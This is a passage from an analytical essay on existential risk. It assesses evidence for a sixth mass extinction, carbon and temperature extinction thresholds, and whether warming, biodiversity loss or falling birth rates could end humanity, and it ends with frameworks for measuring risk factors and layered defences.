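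Extinction rates calculated from fossils nearly always average short bursts over longer periods in this way. Hatfield and colleagues note that if the end-Triassic extinction took 50,000 years, rather than the seven million sometimes assumed, the usual estimate of its rate may be a hundred times too low. So although a modern rate a hundred times the background rate is cause for alarm, it does not by itself show that a mass extinction has begun.

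Barnosky and colleagues tried to get around the problem by imagining that each of the Big Five had happened within 500 years. According to the climate website Skeptical Science, current rates come close to these hypothetical rates only if every threatened species is counted as already lost. This is because a 75% loss in 500 years equals 1,500 extinctions per million species-years, roughly six to ten times even Cowie and colleagues' estimate for the past 500 years.

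Wiens and Saban prefer to compare total losses, which avoids the problem of rates. By that measure, between 0.05% and 13% of species have been lost since 1500, far below the 75% threshold. Hatfield and colleagues conclude that human-caused extinctions over the past 130,000 years have probably exceeded most extinction events since the dinosaurs died out, with the possible exception of one during a global cooling 34 million years ago. They also judge the losses to be far smaller than those of the end-Permian or end-Cretaceous. About 11% of mammal genera have disappeared over those 130,000 years.

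How long it would take to lose 75% of species depends mostly on which species are assumed to die out and how quickly. Barnosky and colleagues calculated that if all threatened amphibians, birds and mammals died out within a century, and losses then continued at the same rate, these groups would lose 75% of their species in about 240 to 540 years. If only the critically endangered species died out, over 500 years, the same calculation gives 4,450 to 11,330 years.

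Both calculations assume that extinction continues at the same rate even after all the species used to calculate that rate are extinct. If every threatened species died out, total losses, including past extinctions, would average only 32% across the groups that Barnosky and colleagues examined. Losses would reach 75% only if species that are safe today came under threat or the first extinctions set off many others. Hatfield and colleagues found no projection based on known threats that reaches 75%.

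New species could make up for some of the losses. Plants and animals that people have moved around the world may evolve into new species, and some biologists think these introductions are already speeding up evolution. However, the new species would mostly be close relatives of existing ones and could not soon replace whole branches of the tree of life.

### A threshold for carbon

It is impossible to tell from the losses so far whether a mass extinction is coming, so some researchers have looked at the causes of mass extinctions instead. They ask how much environmental change accompanied past mass extinctions and how close current change is to that level.

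Rothman (2017), in *Thresholds of catastrophe in the Earth system*, did this for carbon, using 31 disturbances of the carbon cycle over the past 542 million years, including those associated with the Big Five mass extinctions. Each disturbance shifted the proportions of light and heavy carbon in limestone. Organic matter is rich in light carbon, so when it decays and its carbon returns to the sea, the limestone that forms there contains a larger share of light carbon. Rothman used the size and duration of each shift to estimate how much carbon had entered the ocean.

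Rothman's threshold is a critical rate when carbon enters slowly enough that the ocean can offset it, and a critical total when carbon enters too quickly for the ocean to respond. The two limits meet at a crossover time.

The critical rate depends on how much extra carbon the cycle can supply without an unusual source. Normally about 23% of the carbon entering the system leaves it as buried organic matter. If microbes consumed all of it before it was buried, they would return at most an extra 23% to the water. About half of the 31 disturbances lie close to this limit, and four of the Big Five are clearly above it.

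The crossover time is about 10,000 years, roughly how long the modern ocean takes to correct a change in its acidity, partly by dissolving carbonate on the seafloor. Normal inflow would take 140,000 years to replace all the inorganic carbon in the ocean. Rothman assumes that the extra flow grows steadily from zero, so that on average it is half its peak. Multiplying the critical rate by the crossover time gives the critical size:

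(0.23 / 2) × (10,000 / 140,000) ≈ 0.0082

That is 0.82% of the carbon in the ocean. The ocean holds about 38,000 gigatons (billion tonnes), so the threshold is about 310 gigatons.

This figure refers to carbon that enters the sea, which absorbs only 25–30% of the carbon dioxide that people emit. The sea took up about 155 gigatons between 1850 and 2017, half of the threshold. If uptake continued at 2.3 gigatons a year, the recent rate that Rothman used, the total would pass the 310-gigaton threshold in about 2084. Model projections for 2100 run from just below the threshold, with the strictest emission cuts, to 74% above it, with very high emissions.

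The threshold is much less certain than the calculation makes it look. Rothman assumes a margin of error of 50% either way rather than deriving it from measurements, and the lower end of that range equals the 155 gigatons that the sea had already absorbed. The line also separates mass extinctions from other events imperfectly. Eight of the 31 events are clearly above it, but only four of those were mass extinctions, and the Late Devonian extinction is well below it.

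Rothman suggests that the four exceptions might have involved methane from the seabed. Its carbon is so light that less than half as much would explain the shift in the limestone, and all four events would then fall below the line. But the same correction applied to all eight events would leave only the end-Permian clearly above it. The result therefore depends heavily on where the carbon came from, which is often unknown.

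Rothman expects any instability that results from crossing the threshold to take about 10,000 years to peak, so crossing it would not mean a mass extinction this century, even if the crossing happens before 2100. He says nobody knows how the instability would unfold.

### A threshold for temperature

Raia and colleagues use a threshold of 5.2°C of warming, taken from a 2021 study by Haijun Song and others. Song's team divided much of the past 450 million years into 45 intervals of about 10 million years each, then compared the largest temperature change in each interval with the extinction rate of marine animals. Intervals with larger changes tended to have higher extinction rates. The rank correlation was 0.63, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, and it was still 0.54 without the Big Five. In each of the Big Five, the temperature changed by about 5.2°C or more, and faster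 than 10°C per million years.

The threshold of 10°C per million years is almost useless for judging present warming. It equals a thousandth of a degree per century. The Earth is now warming by about 1°C in 50 years, 2,000 times as fast, but many harmless fluctuations would also exceed the threshold if measured over a few decades. As with extinction rates, an average over a very long period is of little use for judging a short one.

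The 5.2°C figure is also problematic because it is the smallest temperature change among the Big Five and comes from the Late Devonian and end-Cretaceous extinctions, when the climate cooled. An asteroid caused the end-Cretaceous cooling and did a great deal of other damage. Of the two extinctions that Song's team linked to warming, the end-Triassic had the smaller rise, about 7.4°C.

The temperatures also come mainly from tropical and subtropical seas, which warm less than the planet as a whole. Kaiho treats 4–5°C of warming at the sea surface as equivalent to about 6.5°C worldwide. At that ratio, 5.2°C at the sea surface would mean roughly 7.5°C worldwide.

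Current projections are much lower. Raia and colleagues cite the 2025 Emissions Gap Report, which projects warming of 2.3–2.5°C above pre-industrial levels by the end of the century if countries fully carry out their 2030 climate plans, and possibly up to 2.8°C. Song's team noted that very heavy use of fossil fuels could cause 5.2°C of warming by about 2100, roughly twice what is now projected.

Raia and colleagues argue that the danger is greater than this gap suggests, because past thresholds come from a world without people. Species could then move to cooler places when the climate warmed. Farms and cities now block many of their routes, while hunting and habitat loss have left populations smaller and less genetically varied, and so less able to adapt. A temperature rise that most species could once have survived might therefore cause a mass extinction today.

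The large mammals of the last ice age are a partial precedent. There is reasonable evidence that climate change and hunting combined to drive some of them extinct, but those extinctions mostly affected big animals and eliminated far less than 75% of species.

Habitat loss seems very likely to lower the threshold, but nobody has measured by how much. Raia and colleagues do not say whether the new threshold would be 4.5°C or 2.5°C, which determines whether currently projected warming would reach it. Their graph of extinction against warming illustrates the idea and is not fitted to data. They expect the effect to be strongest on land, whereas most past warming did more damage in the sea. The sea has also become nearly 30% more acidic, and it has lost at least 2% of its oxygen since the middle of the twentieth century.

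### Strong warming without a mass extinction

The Paleocene–Eocene Thermal Maximum is hard to reconcile with a simple extinction threshold. Its 5–8°C of warming was two to three times what is now projected for 2100, and the disturbance was well above Rothman's critical rate, yet there was no mass extinction. Hatfield and colleagues find that high extinction was limited to sensitive sea life, including reef animals, some plankton and deep-sea foraminifera.

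One possible reason is that the change was slower. Raia and colleagues put current warming at about ten times the pace of that episode. Estimates of the episode's speed vary, partly because researchers measure the duration of different things. Hatfield and colleagues describe the carbon release as taking less than 10,000 years, while Rothman uses 83,000 years for the shift in carbon isotopes. Seafloor carbonate has time to counter the acidity when carbon is released over many thousands of years, but not over two centuries of emissions.

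The state of the land may also have mattered. Kaiho stresses that forests survived the Paleocene–Eocene warming and that no layer of particles in the upper atmosphere blocked sunlight. Many species also moved, which they could do because no cleared or fenced land blocked their way.

If these explanations are right, the episode supports Raia and colleagues' view that the effect of a given amount of warming depends on what else is happening. It also counts against using temperature alone to predict a mass extinction, because anyone who did so here would have expected far more species to die out.

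### Forecasts of future losses

In a forecast to the year 2500, Kaiho tries to account for several causes at once: warming, pollution, deforestation and soot from a nuclear war. The soot would rise into the stratosphere, block sunlight and cool the planet.

For the first three causes, Kaiho compared the size of the change with the share of animal species lost in the present and in three ancient extinctions: the end-Ordovician, the end-Permian and the end-Guadalupian, a smaller extinction about 260 million years ago. For soot, the comparison is the asteroid impact at the end of the Cretaceous. Kaiho then projected each cause into the future, used these comparisons to estimate the resulting species loss, and averaged the estimates.

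The Paleocene–Eocene warming did not fit the pattern, so Kaiho made two versions of the forecast. One assumes that warming is as deadly as it was in past mass extinctions, and the other that it kills fewer than 10% of species, as in the Paleocene–Eocene case. The ranges below mostly reflect the difference between these two assumptions.

| Scenario | No nuclear war | Major nuclear war |
|---|---|---|
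| Most likely case: 3.0°C of warming by 2100, with emissions, pollution and deforestation brought under control over 40–50 years | 12–14% of species lost | 28–31% |
| Worst case: emissions, pollution and deforestation keep rising until about the end of the century or later | 23–33% | 43–51% |

A major war here means one between powers such as the United States and Russia. A smaller war, such as one between India and Pakistan, would raise the loss in the most likely case to 17–19%. These figures are averages for marine animals and four-limbed land animals, and losses are higher on land. Without a war, losses in the most likely case would be 15–21% on land and 3–13% in the sea. Kaiho estimates that keeping the average loss below 10% would require holding warming under 2.5°C in 2100, cutting pollution and deforestation at a similar pace, and avoiding nuclear war.

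None of these losses reaches even Kaiho's 60% threshold for a major mass extinction. But the method is crude, so the numbers are only a rough guide. Kaiho uses mercury as a proxy for all pollution and predicts future mercury from carbon dioxide emissions, so the forecasts for pollution and warming are not independent. Kaiho also uses human population as a proxy for future deforestation, although how much forest a growing population clears depends on what people eat and how they farm.

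The link between deforestation and extinction is weaker still. Today, less than 40% of forest is gone and about 1% of species have been lost. At the end of the Permian, forests disappeared entirely and 80–97% of animal species died out. The forecast depends on how species loss changes with deforestation between these two points, and there is almost no evidence about that.

Oddly, the averaging also lowers the estimated loss when other causes are added to nuclear war. Soot from a major nuclear war alone implies a loss of 40–50% of species, but the estimate falls to 28–31% when Kaiho combines the soot with the most likely levels of warming, pollution and deforestation. This happens because Kaiho treats each cause as a separate measure of the total damage and takes a weighted average. Raia and colleagues expect the causes to add to and worsen one another, but this method allows for neither.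 The weights are also assumptions. In one version deforestation counts for a tenth as much as warming in the sea, and in another the two count equally.

Other forecasts differ widely. A 2015 review by Mark Urban, which Hatfield and colleagues cite, combined published estimates of the risk from climate change and predicted that 8.5% of species would die out with 3°C of warming and 16% with 4.3°C. Wiens, a leading critic of the claim that a sixth mass extinction has begun, told Buehler that climate change could eliminate 30–40% of all species within the next 100 years. That is more than Kaiho's worst case without a nuclear war and about half the loss that a mass extinction requires.

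## Whether warming, ecological decline or falling population could end humanity

Losing a third of all species would leave the planet much poorer, but people might well survive. An argument that environmental decline would lead to human extinction needs three premises.

1. The climate or the living world changes very severely.
2. Food supplies and habitable conditions then fail everywhere, including in cool and wealthy regions.
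3. No group of people adapts well enough to survive and raise children.

The third premise is the hardest to satisfy, because a few thousand people surviving in Patagonia or Tasmania could be enough to make it false. Researchers who think extinction from warming is very unlikely mostly reject the second premise. Their critics reply that people weakened by warming could die of something else, such as war or disease.

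### How hot it could get

Earth has warmed about 1.4°C since pre-industrial times, according to Daily Sabah's *UN warns world on course for 2.6 C warming this century*. Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) gives the United Nations' latest projections of warming by 2100: 2.8°C under current policies, 2.6°C if countries carry out their pledges, and 2.1°C if they also meet their net-zero targets. The outlook is worse than a year earlier because the United States left the Paris Agreement and researchers raised their estimates of past emissions. Under current policies, warming would continue after 2100.

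Hardly anyone expects 2.8°C of warming to kill everybody directly, so the debate is mostly about how likely much greater warming is. In *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord gives two reasons why he now thinks such warming is less likely than he did when he wrote *The Precipice*.

Ord's first reason is that emissions are well below RCP8.5, the highest of the standard scenarios and the basis for many of the direst forecasts. He expects the actual path to lie between the two lowest of the four original scenarios. Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022), in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, also call RCP8.5 implausible. They suggest a more realistic high case, for which climate scientists expect 2.1–3.5°C of warming by 2100, and the latest UN projections are near the middle of that range. Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to Burgess et al*, accept that emissions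 on the scale of RCP8.5 look unlikely, but argue that similar temperatures could still come about if the climate responds more strongly than expected or if emissions continue for longer.

Ord's second reason concerns climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. The doubling alone would cause about 1.2°C of warming, but feedbacks such as extra water vapour add to this. For 40 years researchers could say only that the total was probably between 1.5 and 4.5°C, with about a 1 in 6 chance that it was higher. Much of the existential risk came from that chance of higher warming. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, has since narrowed the likely range to 2.5–4°C and thinks it 95% likely that the figure is below 5°C.

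Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Climate Endgame*, are less reassured and report an 18% chance that climate sensitivity exceeds 4.5°C. That is hard to reconcile with the IPCC's "likely" range, which ends at 4°C. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66%, which leaves at most 34% outside the range. If that remainder splits evenly, at most 17% lies above 4°C, and less than that above 4.5°C.

Very high warming remains possible all the same. Kemp (2023), in *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction*, cites an older estimate by Gernot Wagner and Martin Weitzman of a 10% chance that 700 ppm of carbon dioxide would cause more than 6°C of warming. Each doubling adds roughly the same amount of warming, so one can work out what sensitivity this would take. Starting from the pre-industrial level of 280 ppm:

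log₂(700 / 280) ≈ 1.32 doublings

6°C / 1.32 ≈ 4.5°C per doubling

Under the IPCC's newer ranges, the chance of a sensitivity that high is between about 5% and 17%, so the old estimate is still reasonable. But reaching 700 ppm would require emissions well above the present path, and the oceans would take centuries to warm fully.

### The break-up of ocean clouds

A tipping point could also produce extreme warming. The most dramatic candidate is the breakup of stratocumulus, the low, flat clouds that cover about a fifth of the tropical oceans and reflect 30–60% of the sunlight. These clouds last because their tops lose heat to the dry air above. The cooled air sinks, moist air rises from the sea surface to replace it, and the moisture renews the cloud. More carbon dioxide and water vapour overhead reduce this heat loss and weaken the circulation. If the circulation no longer reaches the sea,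 the cloud layer dries out and breaks into scattered clouds that let in far more sunlight.

Global climate models are too coarse to show low clouds breaking up, because the important turbulence happens over tens of metres or less. In 2019 Tapio Schneider's team simulated a small patch of subtropical ocean in fine detail and raised the carbon dioxide in steps. The clouds survived at 1,200 ppm but had broken up at 1,300 ppm, about three times today's level. The team estimated that losing such clouds around the world would add about 8°C. This would come on top of the roughly 5°C of warming that the carbon dioxide had already caused (Hausfather 2019, *Extreme CO2 levels could trigger clouds ‘tipping point’*). The simulated clouds did not re-form until the carbon dioxide fell below 300 ppm, lower than today's level.

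Schneider's team also supported the 8°C figure with a simple sum. Where these clouds occur, they reduce the sunlight the Earth absorbs by about 110 watts per square metre, compared with 10 for scattered clouds. They cover about 6.5% of the Earth's surface, and the team assumed that each extra watt per square metre, averaged over the planet, causes 1.2°C of warming:

(110 − 10) × 0.065 × 1.2 ≈ 8°C

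The value of 1.2 comes from the more sensitive climate models. If a doubling of carbon dioxide causes 3°C of warming, the IPCC's best estimate, the value is closer to 0.8 and the calculation gives about 5°C, which would still be an enormous jump.

The threshold is even less certain. Sinking air over these regions holds the clouds down, and it will probably weaken as the climate warms, which helps the clouds survive. When Schneider's team assumed a strong weakening, the clouds broke up only at about 2,200 ppm. The climate scientist Andrew Dessler told Hausfather that the result deserved "low confidence" until other groups reproduced it.

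*Exploring subtropical stratocumulus multiple equilibria using a mixed-layer model* (Salazar and Tziperman, 2022) has since reported the same kind of abrupt cloud break-up in a much simpler model. This makes the mechanism more believable but does little to show where the threshold lies, because the results depend heavily on how the model represents rain and the mixing of dry air into the cloud. The model was also designed to explore the earlier finding, so it is not fully independent evidence.

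There may be other routes to a much hotter climate. *A stable hothouse triggered by a tipping mechanism* (Chavez, Rombouts and Ghil, 2026) describes a model in which algae darken the ice on land, which then absorbs more sunlight, while heat-damaged vegetation takes up less carbon. Under RCP8.5, the model tips into a stable climate about 10°C hotter than today's. It reproduces past temperatures with a smaller error than most of the 42 global models used for comparison. But it treats the whole planet as a single point, and the past contains no such tipping event to test it against. Chavez and colleagues caution that the model's simplicity limits confidence in the result.

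Both mechanisms need very high carbon dioxide concentrations. Even RCP8.5 reaches only about 1,100 ppm by 2100, and Hausfather notes that this would require a massive expansion of coal. The most extreme temperatures discussed therefore depend largely on emissions that now look unlikely this century.

### Whether food would fail everywhere

Dangerous heat could affect a large part of humanity well before such extremes. Kemp and colleagues estimate that about 2 billion people could live in places with an average annual temperature above 29°C by 2070, compared with 30 million today, mostly in the Sahara and on the Gulf coast. This projection is based on rapid population growth and 2.8°C of warming by 2070, decades earlier than current policies imply. Burgess and colleagues object that its emissions scenario assumes a coal-dependent world with no climate policy.

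Warming also threatens harvests. Kemp and colleagues cite a study of four major maize-growing regions, which found that the chance of production losses above 10% rises from 7% a year at 2°C of warming to 86% a year at 4°C. Losses that frequent could cause repeated price shocks and famine among people who cannot afford higher prices. Most of the crop would still survive, however, and farmers can switch crops or move to cooler land. Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2026) warns that warming above 3°C would make some regions uninhabitable and displace people on a huge scale, but this falls far short of making the whole world uninhabitable.

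Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill base their optimism on this difference. In *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from climate change at about 1 in 1,000 over the next century, largely because he could not see how warming would make the whole Earth uninhabitable. MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022) argues that large-scale farming would remain possible even with extreme warming, so it is hard to see how warming alone could end civilisation.

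Kemp objects that both have answered the easier question of whether the planet would remain habitable, when people could die out even if parts of it did. He also considers Ord's 1 in 1,000 estimate largely baseless, since even the best forecasters do poorly on political events more than a year ahead. Kemp finds the journalist Mark Lynas more persuasive. In *Our Final Warning* (2020), Lynas concludes from a long review of the science that 6°C of warming would endanger humanity's survival.

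Kemp is right that a region could stay habitable and still have no one living in it. But if habitable regions remain, Kemp and those who agree with him need to explain what would kill the people there. Lynas draws on the end-Permian extinction, but that is weak evidence about people because they can irrigate fields and heat or cool their shelters.

Economic forecasts do not settle the question either. For warming of 2.1–3.5°C, Burgess and colleagues cite estimated losses of about 2–15% of world output in 2100, and they expect average incomes in most countries to more than double even in a pessimistic scenario. Kemp and colleagues reply that the models behind these estimates have well-known flaws. The models mostly extend ordinary economic damage into the future, so they are least reliable for the breakdowns that worry Kemp.

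### What could kill the survivors

Kemp largely agrees with Ord that climate change will not kill everyone directly, and he writes that no single hazard is likely to do so. They disagree about indirect routes to extinction.

Kemp and colleagues give four reasons for concern. Climate change played a part in past mass extinctions and in the collapse of some societies. It could trigger other disasters, such as wars or epidemics. It could put many systems under strain at once, so that failures of food, finance and government reinforce one another. Finally, it could prevent recovery from an unrelated catastrophe. The survivors of a nuclear war, for example, might die in a damaged climate that a rich, peaceful society could tolerate.

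Historical evidence shows that the harm from a change in climate depends heavily on the state of the society. Kemp describes two similar droughts in the Maya city of Caracol. The city survived one with little sign of trouble but fell into a lasting crisis during the other, when it was already suffering from warfare and inequality. Cases like this support the claim that a modest change in climate can help topple a government or empty a city. They are poor evidence that it could cause human extinction, because the Maya survived the loss of their cities, and millions of their descendants live in Central America and Mexico today.

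To show how the causes might combine, Kemp imagines a world that has warmed by 4°C by 2075. Western powers spray reflective particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet, which worsens international tensions and contributes to a nuclear war. The war ends the spraying, and soot from burning cities blocks the sunlight. Once the soot clears, the warming that the particles had been holding back returns within decades. The few billion survivors face depleted seas, new diseases and an altered smallpox virus that escaped from a laboratory. They cannot rebuild industry because the easily reached fossil fuels are gone, and the last human dies in New Zealand.

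Kemp calls the scenario speculative. Its main weakness is the last stage, in which the population falls from a few billion to zero. Each new disaster would have to reach every remaining group, including isolated ones, but diseases spread less easily to small, scattered populations. The scenario makes warming a plausible contributor to an enormous death toll, but it does not explain why nobody would survive.

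Kemp and colleagues also offer a calculation. They divide climate risk into five layers: emissions, the Earth's response, the resulting impacts, the fragility of societies, and human reactions. If each layer has a 99% chance of avoiding a catastrophic outcome and the layers are independent, then the chance that at least one goes wrong is

1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 4.9%

The 99% figure is illustrative, and Kemp and colleagues say the layers are not really independent. The calculation also assumes that failure in a single layer is enough for catastrophe, whereas extinction would probably require several to fail together. If it required all five, the same assumptions would give a probability of 0.01⁵, or 1 in 10 billion. That figure is too low because the layers influence one another, but the gap between the two results shows that the estimate depends almost entirely on how the failures are connected.

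Nobody has measured those connections, which is the best argument for Kemp's complaint that researchers neglect the worst cases. He cites a survey in which more than 60% of responding IPCC authors expected at least 3°C of warming by 2100, although fewer than 10% of the temperature mentions in IPCC reports referred to warming that high. Burgess and colleagues reply that the highest-emission scenarios already account for about half of all scenario mentions in the IPCC's recent reports on climate impacts. Both counts can be correct. A researcher can use RCP8.5, a high-emission scenario, to estimate crop yields without asking whether governments would survive the resulting shortages, and few researchers have studied that question so far.

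Burgess and colleagues also warn that predictions of doom can do harm. They point to the overpopulation scares of the 1960s and 1970s, which contributed to forced sterilisation and China's one-child policy. That is a good reason to state probabilities carefully, but it doesn't affect what they are.

On present evidence, warming looks very unlikely to cause human extinction directly, and the indirect risk is unknown. Kemp says "we do not know" whether ecological disruption could spiral into extinction.

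### Losing the species people depend on

Biodiversity loss raises a similar problem, but there is less research on it. The ecologists Peter Kareiva and Valerie Carranza reviewed the literature in 2018 and found growing scepticism that the loss of species threatens human existence. They argued that only something very unlikely, such as the loss of 90% of biodiversity, could end civilisation. The highest estimate of losses since 1500 is 13%, and no forecast based on known threats comes near 90%.

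Farming is one reason some researchers are confident that ecological decline would not end humanity. People get much of their food from a handful of species that they plant and protect. Wheat, rice and maize do not need insects for pollination, so even a collapse of wild pollinators would leave the main sources of calories in place. Diets would get worse, since many fruits, nuts and vegetables depend on insects.

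The usual reply, which echoes Ehrlich's objection to counting extinctions, is that the decline of a few common species could ruin a fishery even if none of them died out. In Kemp's account, the loss of living things, warming, ocean acidification, fresh water shortages and fertiliser pollution can together push an ecosystem into a different state, such as when a coral reef turns into a bed of algae. The Global Challenges Foundation describes how fish stocks can then decline and fishing families lose their income, leading to hunger and migration.

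This is a sound objection to using species counts as a measure of danger. It also means that Kareiva and Carranza's 90% figure is not a safety limit, because serious harm could begin much earlier. But the ruin of a fishery is a regional disaster, and nobody has described a sequence of such failures that would end farming on every continent. The evidence that interacting pressures could cause poverty and conflict is therefore stronger than the evidence that they could cause extinction.

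### Fewer children in each generation

A falling population could in principle end humanity without any disaster. A population stays level in the long run if women have about 2.1 children each on average, slightly more than two because some children die young and slightly more boys are born than girls. The world average is now only a little above 2.1 and falling, and more than half of all countries are below 2.1. The United Nations projected in 2024 that the world's population would peak at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s.

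Suppose it peaks at ten billion and women everywhere then have 1.5 children each. Each generation would be 1.5 / 2.1, or about 71%, the size of the one before. After *n* generations the population would be

10,000,000,000 × (1.5 / 2.1)ⁿ

To fall to ten thousand, it must shrink by a factor of a million:

n = ln(1,000,000) / ln(2.1 / 1.5) ≈ 13.82 / 0.336 ≈ 41 generations

With 29 years to a generation, that is about 1,200 years. The result is very sensitive to the birth rate.

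| Children per woman | Size of each generation relative to the last | Time to fall from ten billion to ten thousand |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 86% | about 2,600 years |
| 1.5 | 71% | about 1,200 years |
| 1.0 | 48% | about 540 years |

The arithmetic assumes that one birth rate will hold for dozens of generations. The global birth rate has more than halved since the 1960s, in little more than two generations, and few people in 1960 would have forecast today's rate. There is no obvious reason to expect birth rates to be steadier over the next forty generations.

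In *After the Spike* (2025), the economists Dean Spears and Michael Geruso argue that nothing automatically brings birth rates back to the level that keeps a population stable. Among countries with good enough records, they count 26 where the average number of children over a woman's lifetime has fallen below 1.9 since 1950, and none has returned to that level. They worry mainly that fewer people would make fewer discoveries and less progress. They also reject the idea that a shrinking population would solve climate change, because the decline will come too late to make much difference to emissions over the next few decades.

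Their evidence counts against an early or easy recovery, but it covers at most about three generations, so it cannot show what would happen over forty.

Jason Collins and Lionel Page raised an evolutionary objection in 2019, arguing that birth rates should eventually rise again because people from large families tend to have more children themselves, partly for genetic reasons. Culture can have the same effect. Religious communities such as the Amish have large families and keep most of their children in the faith, so they can grow fast even when the world average is 1.5 children per woman.

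Whether such groups would reverse the decline depends on how many of their children stay. Suppose 1% of the ten billion belong to a community whose women have four children each, and 80% of those children remain in it and keep up the custom. The community grows by a factor of

(4 / 2.1) × 0.8 ≈ 1.52

in each generation. If everyone else, including those who leave, has 1.5 children, the world's population falls to about three billion after five generations and then starts to rise. If only half the children stay, the factor is 0.95 and the community shrinks too. A 2022 paper by Samuel Arenberg and colleagues, including Geruso and Spears, makes this point in general terms: passing on a preference for large families is not enough to guarantee growth if too many children abandon it. So the objection shows that extinction is far from inevitable, without showing that recovery is certain.

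Governments and technology could also change the trend over such a long period. Cheaper childcare or better fertility treatment might raise birth rates, though past policies have had limited success. People might also come to want more children once the population is much smaller. But some countries already have fertility rates far below 1.5 children per woman, and others could follow them.

Other dangers could easily matter more, since even a small annual risk adds up over 1,200 years. A smaller population might also struggle to maintain the industries and research that protect it, so depopulation could raise the risk of extinction long before the last generation.

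Some researchers worry that people will become unable to have children. They mainly suspect endocrine disruptors, chemicals in some plastics and pesticides that interfere with hormones. In 2022 Hagai Levine and colleagues combined studies from around the world and estimated that average sperm concentration fell by about half between 1973 and 2018, to 49 million per millilitre. Critics question whether the early and late samples are comparable, since laboratories have changed their methods and the men who provide samples are not typical of all men.

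The cause is also uncertain. Some of these chemicals damage the reproductive systems of laboratory animals, but most of the human evidence is correlational, and obesity and smoking may also contribute. An average of 49 million is still about three times the level below which doctors usually consider a count low. Later marriage, contraception and a preference for smaller families explain much more of the fall in births so far.

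## Social and technological conditions that raise extinction risk

Warming and population decline would be most dangerous if they left people unable to survive another catastrophe. Some researchers say much the same about war, weak institutions and the spread of powerful technology. Any of these could raise extinction risk without killing everyone directly, but it is hard to estimate by how much, and there is a danger of attributing too much risk to them.

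### Measuring a risk factor

In *The Precipice*, Ord makes the idea of a risk factor exact by comparing the world as it is with a world in which the factor is as low as it could go. The factor's contribution is the difference in total existential risk. If X is an existential catastrophe in the coming century and f is the level of the factor, then

contribution = Pr(X | f at its present level) − Pr(X | f at its minimum)

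A risk factor is anything that raises the risk when there is more of it. If more of something lowers the risk, Ord calls it a security factor, and he suggests that better education might be one.

The second term must be the risk if someone lowered the factor, which may differ from the risk in worlds where the factor happens to be low. For example, peaceful worlds may also be rich and well governed, which would make peace look more protective than it is. In the interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), Ord imagines pressing a button that rules out war between great powers and letting everything else follow from that.

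As an example with invented numbers, suppose the chance of a great-power war this century is 40%, and total existential risk is 14% if it happens and 10% if it doesn't.

Present risk: (0.4 × 14%) + (0.6 × 10%) = 11.6%

Risk with no chance of war: 10%

Contribution of war: 1.6 percentage points

A war could raise the risk of extinction even if the fighting itself did not end humanity. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) points out that war could push countries to use weapons of mass destruction or fund the development of worse ones, which might remain a danger after the fighting ends.

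Ord's guess is close to this example. He puts total existential risk over the next century at 1 in 6 and thinks that ruling out great-power war would remove about a tenth of it, or 1 in 60. That is more than he attributes to all natural hazards combined, including asteroids and volcanoes. But the tenth is a personal judgement, and other people's figures for war vary enormously. *Great power conflict*, by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, puts the chance of a new great-power war at about one in three over roughly 30 years. *Can a war cause human extinction?* disputes an estimate that war has about a 1% chance of wiping out humanity over 77 years, or roughly 1 in 7,700 a year. A rival estimate in the same debate is about 6 in 100 trillion a year, around two billion times lower. Data on past wars can't settle the disagreement, because none of those wars came close to killing everyone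 and future weapons may be different.

The contributions of different factors also overlap, so they can't be added up. Suppose 3 percentage points of risk come from a biological weapon that a country would build only if it had a hostile rival and no inspectors could stop it. Ending the rivalry would remove all 3 points, and so would effective inspections. Adding the two contributions would give 6 points, twice the actual risk from the weapon.

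Ord's formula measures how much a risk factor raises risk, but it doesn't show how the factor does so. Other researchers have tried to explain this.

### Vulnerability and exposure

Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, first published in 2018, borrow a formula from the study of disasters:

existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

If a town is at risk from earthquakes, its weak buildings are the vulnerability and its location in an earthquake zone is the exposure. Liu and colleagues sort vulnerabilities and exposures by how they arise.

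| How it arises | Example of a vulnerability | Example of an exposure |
|---|---|---|
| From being human on Earth | People need a constant supply of food, water and air | Supervolcanoes can erupt on the planet where everyone lives |
| From failing to act, or as an indirect side effect | Nobody has deployed an asteroid defence | Fishing fleets overuse the seas |
| From careless action, or as a direct side effect | Farms around the world rely on the same few crops | Farms and cities replace forests |
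| On purpose | Nuclear forces stand ready to launch on a warning that may be false | Countries keep nuclear weapons to deter attack |

The categories of vulnerability correspond roughly to the legal ideas of omission, negligence and intention, which helps identify who could fix a problem and how. For example, the lack of an asteroid defence can be fixed with money, but a nuclear force ready to launch on warning is harder to change because the states that own it accept some risk of an accident in return for a stronger deterrent.

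The formula can't be used for calculation, since nobody has defined units for vulnerability or exposure. The two categories also overlap. Liu and colleagues treat centralised power grids as a vulnerability but suggest that global energy markets are an exposure, though both are dangerous for much the same reason.

Liu and colleagues' boldest claim is that an extinction-level hazard is sufficient for an existential catastrophe but not necessary. They argue that a series of minor shocks could bring down a society that is fragile enough. Their evidence comes mainly from histories of collapsed civilisations, some of which fell suddenly after long periods of apparent stability. Like the Maya case, these histories are evidence about collapse, not extinction. Past collapses were also regional, though Liu and colleagues reply that today's societies are so closely linked that a collapse could be global.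 Even a global collapse would cause extinction only if something also killed the survivors.

### Three layers of defence

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, deal with the survivors directly. They divide humanity's protection into three layers. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience keeps some people alive and able to recover if it does. To cause extinction, a hazard has to get through all three, so its probability is

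p = c × g × e

where c is the chance that it causes a catastrophe, g is the chance that the catastrophe then becomes global, and e is the chance that the global catastrophe then ends in extinction.

Suppose a new pathogen has a 20% chance of causing a serious outbreak this century, one in ten such outbreaks would become a global catastrophe, and one in twenty of those catastrophes would kill everyone.

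0.2 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.001, or 1 in 1,000

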